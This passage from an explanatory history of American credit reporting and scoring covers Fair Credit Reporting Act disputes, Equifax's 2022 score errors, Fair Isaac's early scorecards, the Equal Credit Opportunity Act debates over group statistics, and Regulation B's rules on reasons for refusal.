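| Time allowed for a dispute | A reasonable period | Usually 30 days (1996) |
| Lenders that supply records | No duty to investigate | Must investigate disputes that a bureau passes on (1996) |
| Credit scores | No provision | Disclosure when a score contributes to an adverse action (2010) |
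| Regulations | FTC could not write them | A new regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), can (2010) |

The Congressional Research Service's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2013) describes a law that by then bound the businesses that supplied credit information and those that used it, as well as the bureaus. The duty on lenders mattered most for contesting an entry. Until 1996 a bureau could ask a store whether a debt was real, but the Act did not require the store to look into it.

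### How often the files are wrong

The FTC finally measured accuracy in a study sent to Congress in December 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 people review their reports from the three national bureaus, and 26 per cent found at least one error that might matter to a lender. About one person in five disputed an error and got at least one report changed. About one in 20 had a score that changed by more than 25 points as a result, and one in 250 had a change of more than 100. About 200 million Americans have credit files, so one in 20 would be ten million people, many more than the million that worried Proxmire. The study missed errors that people overlooked. It may also have counted some accurate entries as errors, because a bureau must delete an item that a lender fails to verify.

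Politicians quote the larger figure. *Credit bureau CEOs face four hour grilling in D.C* reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez remarked at a House hearing with the heads of the bureaus that parachutes with a 20 per cent error rate would not sell very well. The one-in-20 figure is a better measure of harm, since many of the corrections barely changed anyone's score. Newer surveys have found more errors but are weaker evidence. In 2021 Consumer Reports, a consumer group, asked nearly 6,000 volunteers to check their files, and 34 per cent found a mistake. People who already suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and many of the mistakes were in details such as names and addresses.

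### What happens to a dispute

When a consumer disputes an entry, the bureau now asks the lender that supplied it to check it, then reports the result to the consumer. The bureau therefore relies mainly on the lender's own account to judge a complaint about that lender's reporting. If the lender confirms the debt, the bureau usually leaves the entry in place.

*Cox v. Credit Acceptance* (2026) concerned a New York man's seventh attempt to remove an account that he said an impostor had opened. He sent a letter, an identity theft report, his driving licence, his Social Security card and his health insurance card. Equifax's notice to the lender described his complaint as "Claims true identity fraud, account fraudulently opened" and asked the lender to confirm his identity. The court held that the lender had investigated reasonably. The court may have been right about the account, but the notice,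 like Bradstreet's numerical key, reduced a person's explanation to a stock phrase.

Some complaints under the Fair Credit Reporting Act fail because they raise legal disputes. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Virginia Federal District Court Confirms FCRA Doesn't Reach Legal Disputes* (2026) describes a man who blamed a negative entry for credit denials and a refused home loan. The bureaus forwarded his disputes to the bank, which verified the account each time. The court found no "inaccuracy", because he was arguing about whether the loan was legally enforceable.

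The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey took a similar view in *Hafez v. Equifax Information Services, LLC* (2021). During the pandemic, Congress suspended payments on federal student loans and told lenders to keep reporting the loans as current if they had been current before. Alia Hafez alleged that her loan servicer had marked her loans "forbearance", that her score had fallen by 97 points and that a landlord had then turned her down. The judge dismissed the complaint because she had not said whether her loans were current before the suspension, but let her file a new one. The judge also said that bureaus need not investigate the legal validity of a debt.

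Other authorities disagree. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reports that the federal appeals court in New York rejected a strict line between factual and legal errors in *Sessa v. TransUnion*. The CFPB's *Credit reporting companies and furnishers have obligations to assure accuracy*, a statement the regulator has since archived, likewise finds no exception in the law for particular types of inaccuracy. A complaint that fails in Virginia might therefore survive in New York.

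Pursuing a dispute can still be difficult under the statute. In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 people from its study who had an unresolved dispute. Eighty-four still believed that their reports were wrong, and half of those planned to give up. Reaching a bureau has sometimes been difficult too. The FTC sued Equifax in 2000 for having too few staff to answer the toll-free number on its reports. Chief Marketer's *Equifax Pays FTC $250,000 Settlement* describes a second case, over blocked calls and long waits. Equifax denied any violation and said that a new product had brought an unprecedented number of calls.

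The CFPB received about 2.7 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2024, some 85 per cent of all the complaints it received. Complaints are not confirmed errors, and the credit bureaus say that credit-repair firms send many of them in bulk. But in January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million after finding that it had ignored documents people sent with their disputes and had let deleted errors return to their files.

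### The wrong scores of 2022

The rights in the 1970 Act were all written for mistakes in the file, but in 2022 Equifax made a mistake in calculating scores. Between 17 March and 8 April, a coding error on an old computer platform caused the company to miscalculate roughly 12 per cent of the scores it sent out, according to Maatman, Riley and McCormack (2023), in *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*. Lenders used the scores to decide on car loans, mortgages and credit cards. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more.

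A person refused a loan in those weeks would have received a notice with the wrong score and standard reasons for it. She could have asked for her file, read every line and found nothing to dispute. The first press reports appeared on 27 May, seven weeks after the error ended.

Seven plaintiffs said the Equifax error had lowered their scores by between 26 and 170 points. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Seeks Dismissal In 'Glitch' Lawsuit* (2023) reports that the lead plaintiff, a Florida woman, was preapproved for a car loan at $350 a month but ended up with one at $504 a month after Equifax reported her score as 130 points too low.

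Equifax argued that the accuracy duty covers the facts in a report but not the score, which it called a statement of "professional judgment". That phrase fairly describes the marks in Dun's rating books, but a score follows a fixed rule that gives only one right answer for a given file. Equifax itself showed this after the error by simulating what the affected scores should have been and comparing them with the ones it had sent, whereas a credit manager in 1925 could not have listed the customers he had misjudged.

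Judge Leigh Martin May let the main claim go forward in September 2023. She noted that the cases Equifax cited involved scores that were misleading but correctly reported. Equifax also argued that it had not been reckless because it was already replacing the old system, but she thought the replacement suggested that Equifax knew the system was antiquated. She dismissed the claim for ordinary negligence because the plaintiffs could not show that Georgia law imposed a duty of care. She also held that private plaintiffs cannot use the Act to get a court order changing a bureau's procedures. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm defends companies, read the ruling as a warning that miscalculated scores clearly fall under the Act. Their reading goes a little beyond the ruling, because the judge decided only whether the plaintiffs had a case to argue.

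The parties settled before trial. Under the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Equifax will pay $100 million while denying that it broke the law. The settlement covers about four million people, identified through Equifax's own comparison of scores. The court gave preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). DiCello Levitt's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* gives 22 January 2027 as the date of the final hearing. Both describe it as the largest settlement of its kind under the Act. If everyone covered shared the fund, each would get about $25 before lawyers' fees, compared with the extra $154 a month the Florida woman paid on her car loan. Only people who file claims will receive a share.

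## The Fair Isaac scorecard, 1958 to the 1970s

To make a fixed rule for choosing borrowers, a lender needs records of how earlier borrowers repaid. In the late 1930s, David Durand, the economist who found income a weak guide to repayment, gathered such records from 37 lenders, including banks, finance companies and firms that financed car sales. He explains in *How Risks Can Be Studied* (1941) that he asked each lender for about equal numbers of good and bad loans, because bad loans were rare and an ordinary sample of 200 might have included only ten, too few to study.

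One New England bank sent records of 100 good borrowers and 100 bad ones. Of the good borrowers, 45.5 per cent had been in the same occupation for ten years or more, compared with 22 per cent of the bad ones. The difference, 23.5, is the trait's score on the index, where income scored only 9.6. But if the bank had refused everyone with less than ten years, it would have lost more than half its good customers. Refusing people in their first year at a job was more practical. Across the commercial banks, they made up 13 per cent of the bad loans and under 6 per cent of the good ones.

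According to Durand's *Summary of Findings* (1941), bankers had paid almost no attention to how long an applicant had lived at one address, though it turned out to matter. Durand had no figures on moral character or past payment, the two things credit managers talked about most.

Durand also combined several traits into a single rating. In the lowest class, which included young mechanics with short job records, no bank account and no property, bad loans were four times as common as in the whole sample. In the highest class they were a fifth as common. Yet Durand's *Appraisal of Results* (1941) advised lenders to expect little from the rating, because refusing even the lowest class would gain them almost nothing. Suppose that out of every $100 a lender takes in, $25 is profit, $15 goes to collecting from late payers and $60 covers everything else, including $20 of overhead that the lender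 must pay with or without the loan. Refusing a borrower saves $40 of running costs and gives up $100 of income, so the loan is worth making until it costs $60 to collect. That is four times the average collection cost, so loans to Durand's lowest class would almost exactly break even.

He tentatively concluded that these lenders had already been careful enough. He thought his formulas would interest students of statistics more than practical credit executives.

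### How Fair Isaac made a card

William Fair and Earl Isaac had worked at the Stanford Research Institute in operations research, a field developed in the military that applies mathematics to practical decisions. Their first scientific employee, Earl Follett, suggested that they work on how to choose borrowers. Fair and Isaac wrote to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders, and only the American Investment Company of St. Louis, then the fourth-largest finance company in the United States, replied. By 1958 it had one scorecard for the St. Louis area and another for Louisiana, and by 1969 seven regional cards covered its 800 offices.

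*What Lenders See* (Poon 2012) reconstructs how the firm made these cards, largely from interviews with retired staff. They were proud of the old company and some resented its new management, but what they remember of the daily work is detailed and not very flattering, which makes their accounts easier to believe.

Fair Isaac built its scorecards from the records of closed accounts. An analyst and the lender's managers picked a few branches that seemed typical, and the analyst photographed the records there on microfilm, since finance companies still kept most of them by hand. Larry Rosenberger, who later ran Fair Isaac, was fresh out of university in July 1974 when he spent ten days photographing ledger cards for the mail-order firm Spiegel in places such as Ironton and Maumee.

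Each file had to include the original application and the state of the account some time later, as Poon (2007) explains in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*. The analyst then labelled the account good or bad, but lenders defined "bad" differently: one missed payment, two within a year, or three months without a payment. Ellen Marsh, the invented office clerk who paid her furniture dealer four months late, would be bad by all of these definitions. She would be good if the lender counted only debts it never recovered. The lender's definition determined what the finished score would predict, and applicants never learned which definition the lender had chosen.

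Women living near the firm's office in Marin County, north of San Francisco, then turned the photographs into numerical codes. They worked at home, often at the kitchen table, for between 7 and 20 cents a file. Each had a thick binder of rules but still had to interpret the files, because every lender kept its ledgers differently. Nothing in the files was written out as "he's been three times thirty days late in nice English", one coder remembered. One woman in each group of five checked the others' work. The scorecard took judgment away from the credit manager, but it depended on many small judgments by people who never met the applicants.

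Keypunch operators put the codes on cards, and the analyst ran the cards through a computer, which Fair Isaac at first rented during off-peak hours. Most lenders had no computer, so they received the result on paper. Field trials showed that clerks could add reliably but had trouble multiplying, so the firm kept to ten or twelve questions and one column of figures. A scorecard cost roughly $32,000 in 1976.

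### From shares to points

An answer is useful if it is more common among people who repaid than among people who did not, or the other way round. A standard way to measure this is to divide the answer's share among good accounts by its share among bad ones and take the natural logarithm (ln) of the result. Montgomery Ward, a retailer that had been Fair Isaac's client since 1960, gave Congress two illustrations in 1975, which work out like this:

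| Answer | Share of good accounts | Share of bad accounts | Ratio | Weight (ln of ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 1.50 |
| Does not own a home | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | −2.08 |
| Is male | 60% | 60% | 1 | 0 |

A trait that is equally common in both groups says nothing about repayment, so its weight is zero. (A law of 1974 was about to stop lenders from discriminating by sex, and Congress was considering whether to add age and race.)

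Logarithms let a clerk with a pencil add instead of multiply. Suppose a store has 20 good accounts for every bad one. Among homeowners the odds are 20 × 4.5, or 90 to 1, and among renters they are 20 × 0.125, or 2.5 to 1. Each further answer would multiply the odds again. Adding the logarithms of the ratios gives the logarithm of their product.

The raw weights are awkward decimals, so the analyst multiplies them all by the same number to turn them into points. If 20 points represent a doubling of the odds, the multiplier is 20 divided by ln 2, or about 28.9. Owning a home is then worth 43 points and renting −60. Adding 65 to both gives 108 and 5, which removes the minus sign without changing how applicants rank, since every total rises by the same amount. Only the 103-point gap between the two answers has meaning. It equals a little over five doublings, which matches the 36-fold difference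 between odds of 90 to 1 and 2.5 to 1.

Simple addition is exact only if the answers are unrelated to one another within the good group and within the bad group, and they usually are related. Homeowners tend to stay at one address for years, so a card that asks about both home ownership and time at address would count much the same fact twice. Analysts can avoid this by estimating all the weights together, with methods such as the discriminant analysis that Durand had used. Myers and Forgy (1963), in *The Development of Numerical Credit Evaluation Systems*, tested how much this extra work helped, using retail credit applications to a finance company. Giving every useful question the same weight did as well as the more sophisticated techniques, though one variant of discriminant analysis did better among the lowest scores, where a lender can avoid the most losses while turning away the fewest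 good customers. Most of the gain apparently came from asking the right questions and adding up the answers the same way each time.

### Two applicants at the Example Bank

In 1977 Fair Isaac's newsletter printed a specimen card for an "Example Bank". Poon, who reproduces it, thinks it is probably a composite, though with realistic points. Two applicants who differ in only two answers would score as follows (the incomes are presumably monthly):

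| Question | First applicant | Points | Second applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 4.5 to 12.4 | 38 | 4.5 to 12.4 | 38 |
| Finance company loans | None | 22 | One | 0 |
| Department store accounts | One | 15 | One | 15 |
| Years at address | 3.5 to 7.49 | 38 | 3.5 to 7.49 | 38 |
| Bank accounts | Checking and savings | 34 | Checking and savings | 34 |
| Income | $700 to $1,199 | 47 | $700 to $1,199 | 47 |
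| Worst credit bureau entry | None | 16 | One bad entry | −13 |
| Credit inquiries in six months | None or one | 10 | None or one | 10 |
| **Total** | | **220** | | **169** |

The lender's managers chose the cut-off score. If a store earns $40 on a good account and loses $400 on a bad one, it breaks even at ten good accounts for each bad one, so it should set its cut-off at the score where past accounts had about that ratio. Fair Isaac supplied the statistics for this along with the card. If the Example Bank's cut-off is 180, the first applicant gets credit and the second does not.

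Neither of her two differences would have caused the refusal on its own. She would have scored 198 with only the finance company loan and 191 with only the bad entry, and both scores are above the line. If the bad entry was a mistake, the Fair Credit Reporting Act allowed her to have the bureau remove it, which would raise her score to 198. She had no such remedy for the 22 points she lost over the loan. A customer who had repaid a finance company in full lost the same 22 points, because the card recorded only whether the loan existed.

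The order of the questions also saved money. The first six came from the application form and the last two from a credit bureau report, which cost about $1.25. On this card the bureau questions could add at most 26 points or subtract at most 50. With a cut-off of 180, a clerk could refuse anyone with fewer than 154 points on the first six and approve anyone with 230 or more without ordering a report. The two applicants here had 194 and 172, so both needed one. Fair Isaac used this saving as a selling point, though a lender would have had to skip 25,600 reports to recover the price of a $32,000 card.

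### Scorecards against credit officers

Later accounts credit the first systems with cutting delinquencies by up to 20 to 30 per cent for a similar volume of loans, or with letting a lender make 20 to 30 per cent more loans at the same delinquency rate. These figures are plausible but hard to check. In a proper test, a credit officer and a scorecard would judge the same applicants, and the lender would lend to all of them, including those both had rejected. Closed accounts can show how many of the officer's bad accounts the scorecard would have rejected, and how many of his good ones, but they include nobody he turned away. Lewis Tappan's free trial of the Mercantile Agency was similarly one-sided, because it tested the agency's reports only against a merchant's bad debts.

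Fair Isaac did not measure the benefit of its scorecards in money. One analyst told Poon that in five years there he never saw the benefit discussed in dollars. The firm counted cases and assumed that 10 per cent fewer bad accounts meant 10 per cent less bad debt.

Many lenders doubted that they had a problem for a scorecard to solve. Poon argues that they blamed most late payment on poor handling of accounts and worried far more about the cost of clerks, paperwork and collectors. This helps to explain why sales were slow through the 1960s, and it agrees with Durand's finding that careful lenders had little left to gain from stricter selection. This explanation is less convincing for American Investment, whose president said in 1961 that the loans it wrote off came to only slightly less than its net profit of $7.1 million. Cutting those losses by a fifth would have brought in well over $1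 million a year before tax. Bill Fair told a Senate hearing in the late 1970s that lenders used scores in 20 to 30 per cent of the tens of millions of credit decisions they made each year.

Lenders could also overrule the total, which the trade calls an override. Fair Isaac had first presented the card as an aid to the person deciding, not a replacement. A manager might approve someone below the cut-off because he knew the family, or refuse someone above it because the answers looked false. Counts of overrides from these years are hard to find, so it is unclear how far the scores had replaced managers' judgment. A lender could record each override and check how the account turned out, to learn whether its managers knew something the card left out. This worked only for applicants a manager had approved, because those he refused had no accounts to check.

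### The people who were never in the files

Selection bias made Durand cautious about his income figures, and it is a more serious problem for the scorecard itself. He warned that his formulas could only help to remove more bad risks after the usual screening. A trait might look useless because lenders were already considering it, and he added that this was no reason to give it less weight.

A hypothetical credit manager sees 1,000 renters a year and accepts only the 100 with excellent references. Five of them default, the same rate as among his homeowners. An analyst studies the closed accounts, finds that renters default no more often than homeowners, and gives renting no weight in the scorecard. The store then dismisses the manager and has clerks use the scorecard, and they accept all 1,000 renters. But one in five of the 900 he would have turned away defaults. The store now has 185 bad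 accounts among its renters instead of five, although the analyst's arithmetic was correct.

The Example Bank's card may reflect this. It gave 35 points to applicants with less than a year in their job but only 30 to those with between one and four and a half years, a rule that a credit manager would have been unlikely to invent. New employees may really have been better risks, or the bank may have accepted them only when something else about them was reassuring.

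Analysts try to repair the bias with reject inference, which means estimating how the refused applicants would have repaid and adding them to the sample. The simplest version scores the refused applicants with the card made from the accepted ones, labels them good or bad in the proportions the card predicts, and recalculates the weights. This does not correct the bias in the renters' case, because the references that distinguished accepted renters from refused ones were never on the form. The first card predicts that 5 per cent of the 900 refused renters will default, so the analyst adds 45 bad accounts where there should be 180, and renting still looks harmless.

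The analyst can instead assume that refused people are, say, three times as likely to default as accepted people with the same score. The resulting estimate, 135, is closer to the truth here, but the assumption is a guess that the data cannot confirm. Evidence from outside the store's files is better. A credit bureau may have records of how the refused applicants repaid other lenders, if any lent to them. The store could also accept 100 of the 900 at random, of whom about twenty would default. This would measure the default rate among refused applicants directly, but the store would have to bear the losses.

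Because a scorecard was a refined copy of one lender's past choices, it did not work well on other groups of borrowers. A banker at Republic Bank of Dallas was amazed that the system built for the bank's credit card could not tell good accounts from bad in its check-credit business. By 1975, Montgomery Ward had 26 different scorecards for its own customers.

### The clerk and the applicant

The interview hardly changed for the clerk. American Investment's staff still asked about age, marital status, housing, work and whether the applicant had a telephone. They no longer needed years of experience to reach a decision, and they could point to the score if a superior asked why an account had gone bad. But a clerk who believed an applicant could not record that on the scorecard and would have to persuade a manager to override the total.

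The scorecard treated applicants more evenly, since a clerk who disliked someone's clothes had nowhere to record it. Applicants also knew what the store was counting because they had just answered the questions, whereas merchants in the Mercantile Agency's ledgers often did not know what their neighbours were writing about. But applicants, like Ellen Marsh in 1975, lost the chance to explain.

Poon reports that Fair Isaac's customers were instructed to keep the points secret, in case applicants changed their answers to score higher. This was sensible for the Example Bank's card, on which an applicant who left the income line blank earned 59 points, the same as one with the highest income. If the second applicant had left it blank, her total would have been 181, and she would have got her account.

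## The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the argument over group statistics

A scorecard could give points for any trait that separated good accounts from bad ones, and in the early 1970s those traits often included sex, marital status and age. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 made it illegal to discriminate by sex or marital status in any part of a credit transaction. Congress re-enacted the law in 1976 and added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the use of rights under consumer credit law. At hearings between 1974 and 1979, legislators, lenders and Fair Isaac argued over whether a lender should be allowed to judge people by how others like them have behaved. Poon follows the argument through the congressional record.

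### Individuals and classes

Staff economists at a federal commission had already advised against a ban. They reported in 1972 that a lender who refused good customers out of prejudice would lose them to a rival, so competition would correct the problem. They also recommended credit scoring to tell good customers from bad. Five of the commission's six political members dissented from parts of the report. Card companies and banks made the economists' argument to Congress. When Senator Joseph Biden asked an executive of National BankAmericard whether avoiding discrimination was just good business, the executive agreed.

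Letters from older people described lenders withdrawing or refusing credit. Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank, asked customers who reached 63 to stop using their check-credit accounts. A Mr Brown of Lakewood, New Jersey, was invited to apply for a MasterCharge card but was turned down, he believed because he was retired. He had a retirement income of more than $14,000, $50,000 in securities, an apartment with no mortgage and a debt of $50 to Texaco. Competition was unlikely to help people like him, because many card issuers gave customers free life insurance that covered only people under 65, and so had the same reason to refuse anyone older.

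The legislators started from the undisputed premise that credit should go to people able and willing to repay. They added that ability and willingness belong to the individual, and that being a woman or being 70 is no evidence of either. Representative Leonor Sullivan concluded that lenders must judge applicants on their own creditworthiness and "not as statistics of loss experience among a class of debtors". Arthur Flemming, who chaired the US Commission on Civil Rights, thought older people deserved individual treatment even if a study found them slightly riskier. No statistic can refute his position, but holding it means accepting that lenders will sometimes lose money as a result.

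Richard Cremer, a credit manager at Montgomery Ward, defended the use of scorecards in 1975. He said that Congress was attacking an old practice called blackballing, in which a store refused everyone in a suspect group. Ward's scorecards placed each applicant in about a dozen groups, and no single trait could cause a refusal. The simplest of its 26 scoring systems allowed three-quarters of a million combinations of answers, and the most complex allowed 124 billion. A trait that stopped predicting repayment would lose its points. Ward's therefore wanted to keep using age and marital status.

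The number of combinations is less impressive than it sounds because a scorecard doesn't examine each one. It adds the same points for an answer whoever gives it, so a woman who loses ten points for her sex loses them whatever else is true of her. Any trait can decide the outcome for people near the cut-off, even though no single trait decides the total. Sheldon Feldman of the FTC made this point by describing two applicants who matched in everything but race, one of whom could get the loan and the other not if race carried points.

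But Ward's argument was stronger than its arithmetic. Nobody can observe in advance whether an applicant will repay. A credit manager who trusts a man because he has held the same job for ten years is relying on what other men with steady jobs have done. A legislator who calls income a fair test is relying on what other people with similar incomes have done. Every judgment about whether an applicant will repay compares the applicant with some group. Congress could still forbid certain comparisons, but it needed a reason beyond the fact that they judged applicants by group.

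The Interbank Card Association, a group of lenders, also asked Congress to ban only decisions made "solely" on grounds such as race, but Congress left that word out. Had the word been included, a scorecard could hardly have broken the law, because it never relied on one trait.

### Race at Household Finance

Household Finance, a large consumer lender, had tried giving points for race. Feldman told Congress that the company's guide might give seven points to a white applicant, four to one of Spanish origin and none to a Black applicant. Senator Proxmire called this shocking. The company replied that the guide was an outside firm's short-lived experiment, and that it had dropped the guide voluntarily in 1970, before the Justice Department investigated. Poon identifies the firm as Fair Isaac.

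Robert Sanderson, who worked on the project, told Poon a more flattering story. At a meeting, a Household executive said he had a feeling that a Black man would not pay as well as a white man in the same circumstances. Earl Isaac proposed to check. The firm made two scorecards from the company's records, one with race and one without, and six weeks later reported that they gave the same results. Sanderson also said that race did predict repayment "if you didn't know anything" else about the applicant. The two findings are compatible, as some invented figures show:

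| Time in job | White borrowers | Black borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Five years or more | 800, of whom 40 default (5%) | 400, of whom 20 default (5%) |
| Less than five years | 200, of whom 30 default (15%) | 600, of whom 90 default (15%) |
| All | 1,000, of whom 70 default (7%) | 1,000, of whom 110 default (11%) |

A lender who knew only borrowers' race would see a default rate of 7 per cent in one group and 11 per cent in the other, and might award points for race. If the lender also knew how long each person had held a job, it would find no difference in default rates between Black and white borrowers with similar job records, and race would earn no points.

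Poon objects that the experiment covered only people to whom Household had already lent, the selection bias that had worried Durand. The company's application form had a box for marking applicants as Black or Spanish, so its staff knew the race of the people they chose. They may have accepted only those Black applicants who most resembled their better-paying white customers. In that case the two groups would have similar repayment records, however the people Household turned away would have repaid. The story also rests on one proud employee's memory more than thirty years later, although the public record confirms the points.

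### Fair's advice to the Senate

Bill Fair made his case at a Senate hearing on a bill about credit card "redlining," the practice of refusing people because of where they live. Poon dates the hearing to 1978, but Carl Levin, who questioned Fair, entered the Senate in January 1979. Levin asked whether the law should let a lender consider race if it predicted repayment. Fair said yes, and gave the same answer for religion, sex, age, marital status and ethnic origin. He added that he would obey the ban on using these traits as long as it was law.

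Fair argued that if Congress barred lenders from using a trait that helped to predict repayment, they would accept more bad borrowers for every good one, making the system less fair. Ward's had similarly defined fairness as refusing an applicant only when an accurate calculation from relevant experience shows too much risk.

He then told the senators how to help a group if they wanted to. "If you want to favor blacks, women, divorcees, older, younger people, say so," he said. Congress could order lenders to accept 1 per cent or 10 per cent more women, and they would do it, knowing exactly what was required. Anyone could then measure whether the policy worked and what it cost, both of which a ban on information hides.

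This is a serious argument about accountability, and Fair was right that removing a trait from a scorecard doesn't remove its influence. If a banned trait improves the prediction, related traits, such as occupation or neighbourhood, will take over part of its weight. But Isaac's experiment, if it was sound, undermines Fair's warning about accuracy, at least for race, because Household would have lost almost nothing under the ban. Fair also treated past accounts as a neutral standard, but Poon points out that if a lender's old decisions were racist or sexist, its scorecard will be too.

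### Traits with no explanation

Noel Capon, a professor of marketing at Columbia University, attacked the "brute force empiricism" of credit scoring in the *Journal of Marketing* in 1982. He objected that designers collected as many facts as they could and kept whatever distinguished good accounts from bad, without asking why it did. He found that the traits in use included the first letter of the applicant's surname. Capon thought a trait should have some explanatory connection with repaying a debt, as income and past payment do. Neither Congress nor Fair had focused on this connection.

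One reason to agree with him is that useless traits can appear predictive by chance. If a designer tries 100 of them and keeps any that would pass by luck one time in twenty, about five will get through. Testing the scorecard on new accounts would expose most of these, but not a trait that predicts well because it stands in for something else, and surnames often indicate ethnic origin. Another reason is that people can pay off a debt to improve their score, but nobody should have to change their name to get a credit card.

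Capon's test is weak because explanations are easy to invent. The credit writer who claimed that young women in offices tended to live beyond their means had an explanation, but it was worse evidence than a table of past accounts. Requiring a plausible explanation for each trait would have stopped lenders from using surnames, but it might have let them keep relying on many old prejudices. Congress never adopted such a test. The Federal Reserve Board's rules ban a short list of traits and require lenders to disclose any others that affect a decision, however odd they are.

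### What Regulation B required

The Board implemented the Act through Regulation B. Lenders may not use a banned trait to decide who gets credit, so Household's seven, four and zero would now be clearly illegal. Outside mortgage lending, lenders usually may not ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex either.

Age got separate treatment because lenders insisted that it predicted repayment. A scorecard may give points for age only if it is an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" system. This means that the designer must compare creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, and must build and test the system by accepted statistical methods. The lender must use it for a legitimate business purpose and recheck its predictions periodically. But applicants aged 62 or over must still get at least as many points as the most favoured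 younger group. If people in their forties get 25 points and people in their twenties get 10, a woman of 70 must get at least 25. The rule would have helped Mr Brown, but a scorecard can still give a 25-year-old fewer points for being young.

A lender can still use a scorecard that falls short of the standard, but the regulation classifies it as "judgmental" and it cannot include points for age.

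The Board also adopted the effects test, which covers practices that mention no banned trait. The Supreme Court had developed the test in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company had shut out many Black workers by requiring a high school diploma for jobs that did not need one. The two congressional reports on the 1976 Act supported applying it to credit. David Hsia, a lawyer on the Board's staff who visited Fair Isaac in June 1977 to learn how scoring worked, described how the test would work.

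Suppose the lender in the table refuses everyone with less than five years in a job, and that its applicants resemble its borrowers. It would approve 40 per cent of Black applicants and 80 per cent of white ones. An applicant who sues must first show this difference. The Black approval rate is half the white rate, and in employment cases courts and agencies often treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. The lender can reply that people with less than five years in a job default three times as often as others. The applicant must then identify another method that would serve the lender as well and exclude fewer Black people. She might propose counting on-time rent payments, which would let the lender accept the more reliable applicants among those with less than five years in a job.

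Under the effects test, a lender must justify a practice that leads to different approval rates between groups, but it need not approve the groups at equal rates. Equal approval rates are only one of the formal definitions of fairness. Sanderson accepted that a fair scorecard would refuse more people from less privileged groups, because they score lower.

The test also gave lenders a reason to buy scorecards. A store with a scorecard had the data used to build it, but a store that relied on a credit manager had no figures to show that his hunches related to repayment. In 1976 the American Bankers Association's magazine told banks that made many consumer loans and did not use point-scoring to "start doing so – fast, and well". Sanderson told Poon that the Act "turned out to be a real benefit to Fair Isaac". Poon concludes that Fair lost the argument over principle but his product succeeded.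 Scorecards were the easiest way to apply criteria consistently, as the Commission on Civil Rights had asked lenders to do in 1974, but they relied on statistical findings, which the Commission had asked lenders to avoid altogether.

Plaintiffs have found the test hard to use against scores. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022), knew of no successful challenge to credit scores on these grounds. One obstacle is the rule against asking applicants about race, which means that outside mortgage lending nobody has the figures a plaintiff needs to start a case. Lenders may collect data on race to test themselves, but few do, perhaps because the results could help someone sue them. The CFPB, which took over Regulation B in 2011, has sometimes estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. In a 2007 study, the Federal Reserve matched credit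 records with Social Security data and concluded that scores had a "differential effect" on racial groups but no disparate impact, because they did not act as proxies for race. That conclusion depends on the Fed's definition of a proxy, which Kumar and colleagues think is too narrow.

### How a score becomes a reason

The 1976 Act entitled refused applicants to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, a lender can send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant of her right to ask for them. Saying only that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Ellen Marsh lacked this protection in 1975, when the points table could have penalised her for being single without her knowing.

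A scorecard produces no reasons by itself, only a total, so someone has to choose a method for extracting them. The Board's commentary on the regulation suggests comparing the applicant's points on each question with an average. One acceptable average comes from applicants who passed by a small margin, and another comes from all applicants. The second applicant at the Example Bank, who scored 169 against a cut-off of 180, shows how this works. Her points are those on Fair Isaac's specimen card, and the averages are invented:

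| Question | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credit bureau entry | −13 | 3 | 16 |
| Finance company loans | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Department store accounts | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| The other five questions together | 167 | 152 | None |
| **Total** | **169** | **185** | |

The bank's computer, or a clerk with a list, turns the largest shortfalls into standard phrases called reason codes. Her letter would give a bad entry on her credit report as the main reason and a finance company loan as the next. If the bank used the averages for all applicants, and these were 4 points for the credit report entry and 19 for the loan, her shortfalls would be 17 and 19. The loan would then become the main reason, although nothing about her or the scorecard had changed, and either letter would be lawful.

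Either letter would give her two true facts, but not the cut-off, the points, or the fact that she would have passed with only one of the two against her. If the bank always sent three reasons, the third would be her department store account, which lost her one point. The Board's commentary discourages giving more than four reasons, on the ground that a longer list is unlikely to help.

The commentary does require lenders to disclose strange traits. If the age of an applicant's car was a main reason for the refusal, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a debt. This falls well short of what Capon wanted, but it exposes such traits to public complaint. The redlining bill on which Fair testified was a response to one of Fair Isaac's own codes, from which refused applicants had learned that where they lived counted against them.

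A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of facts in ways that depend on one another, so no fact has a fixed number of points that a lender can compare with the others. Lenders use a second calculation to estimate how much each fact contributed, for example by averaging how much the score changes when they add the facts in different orders. Two such methods can produce different reasons for the same applicant. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving accurate and specific reasons. A lender that cannot give them may not use the model, and a lender that estimates them must be able to confirm that the estimates are accurate. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB also warned lenders not to pick the nearest phrase from the regulation's sample form if it was not the real reason.

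An applicant's right to reasons comes from the law that these circulars interpret, so it does not depend on whether the CFPB keeps the circulars. The agency's 2026 revision of Regulation B also left the section on notices unchanged, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) by the National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for low-income consumers. No federal rule yet prescribes how to derive reasons from a complex model, so lenders choose the method, and an applicant who doubts the stated reasons cannot repeat the calculation.

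### The removal of the effects test

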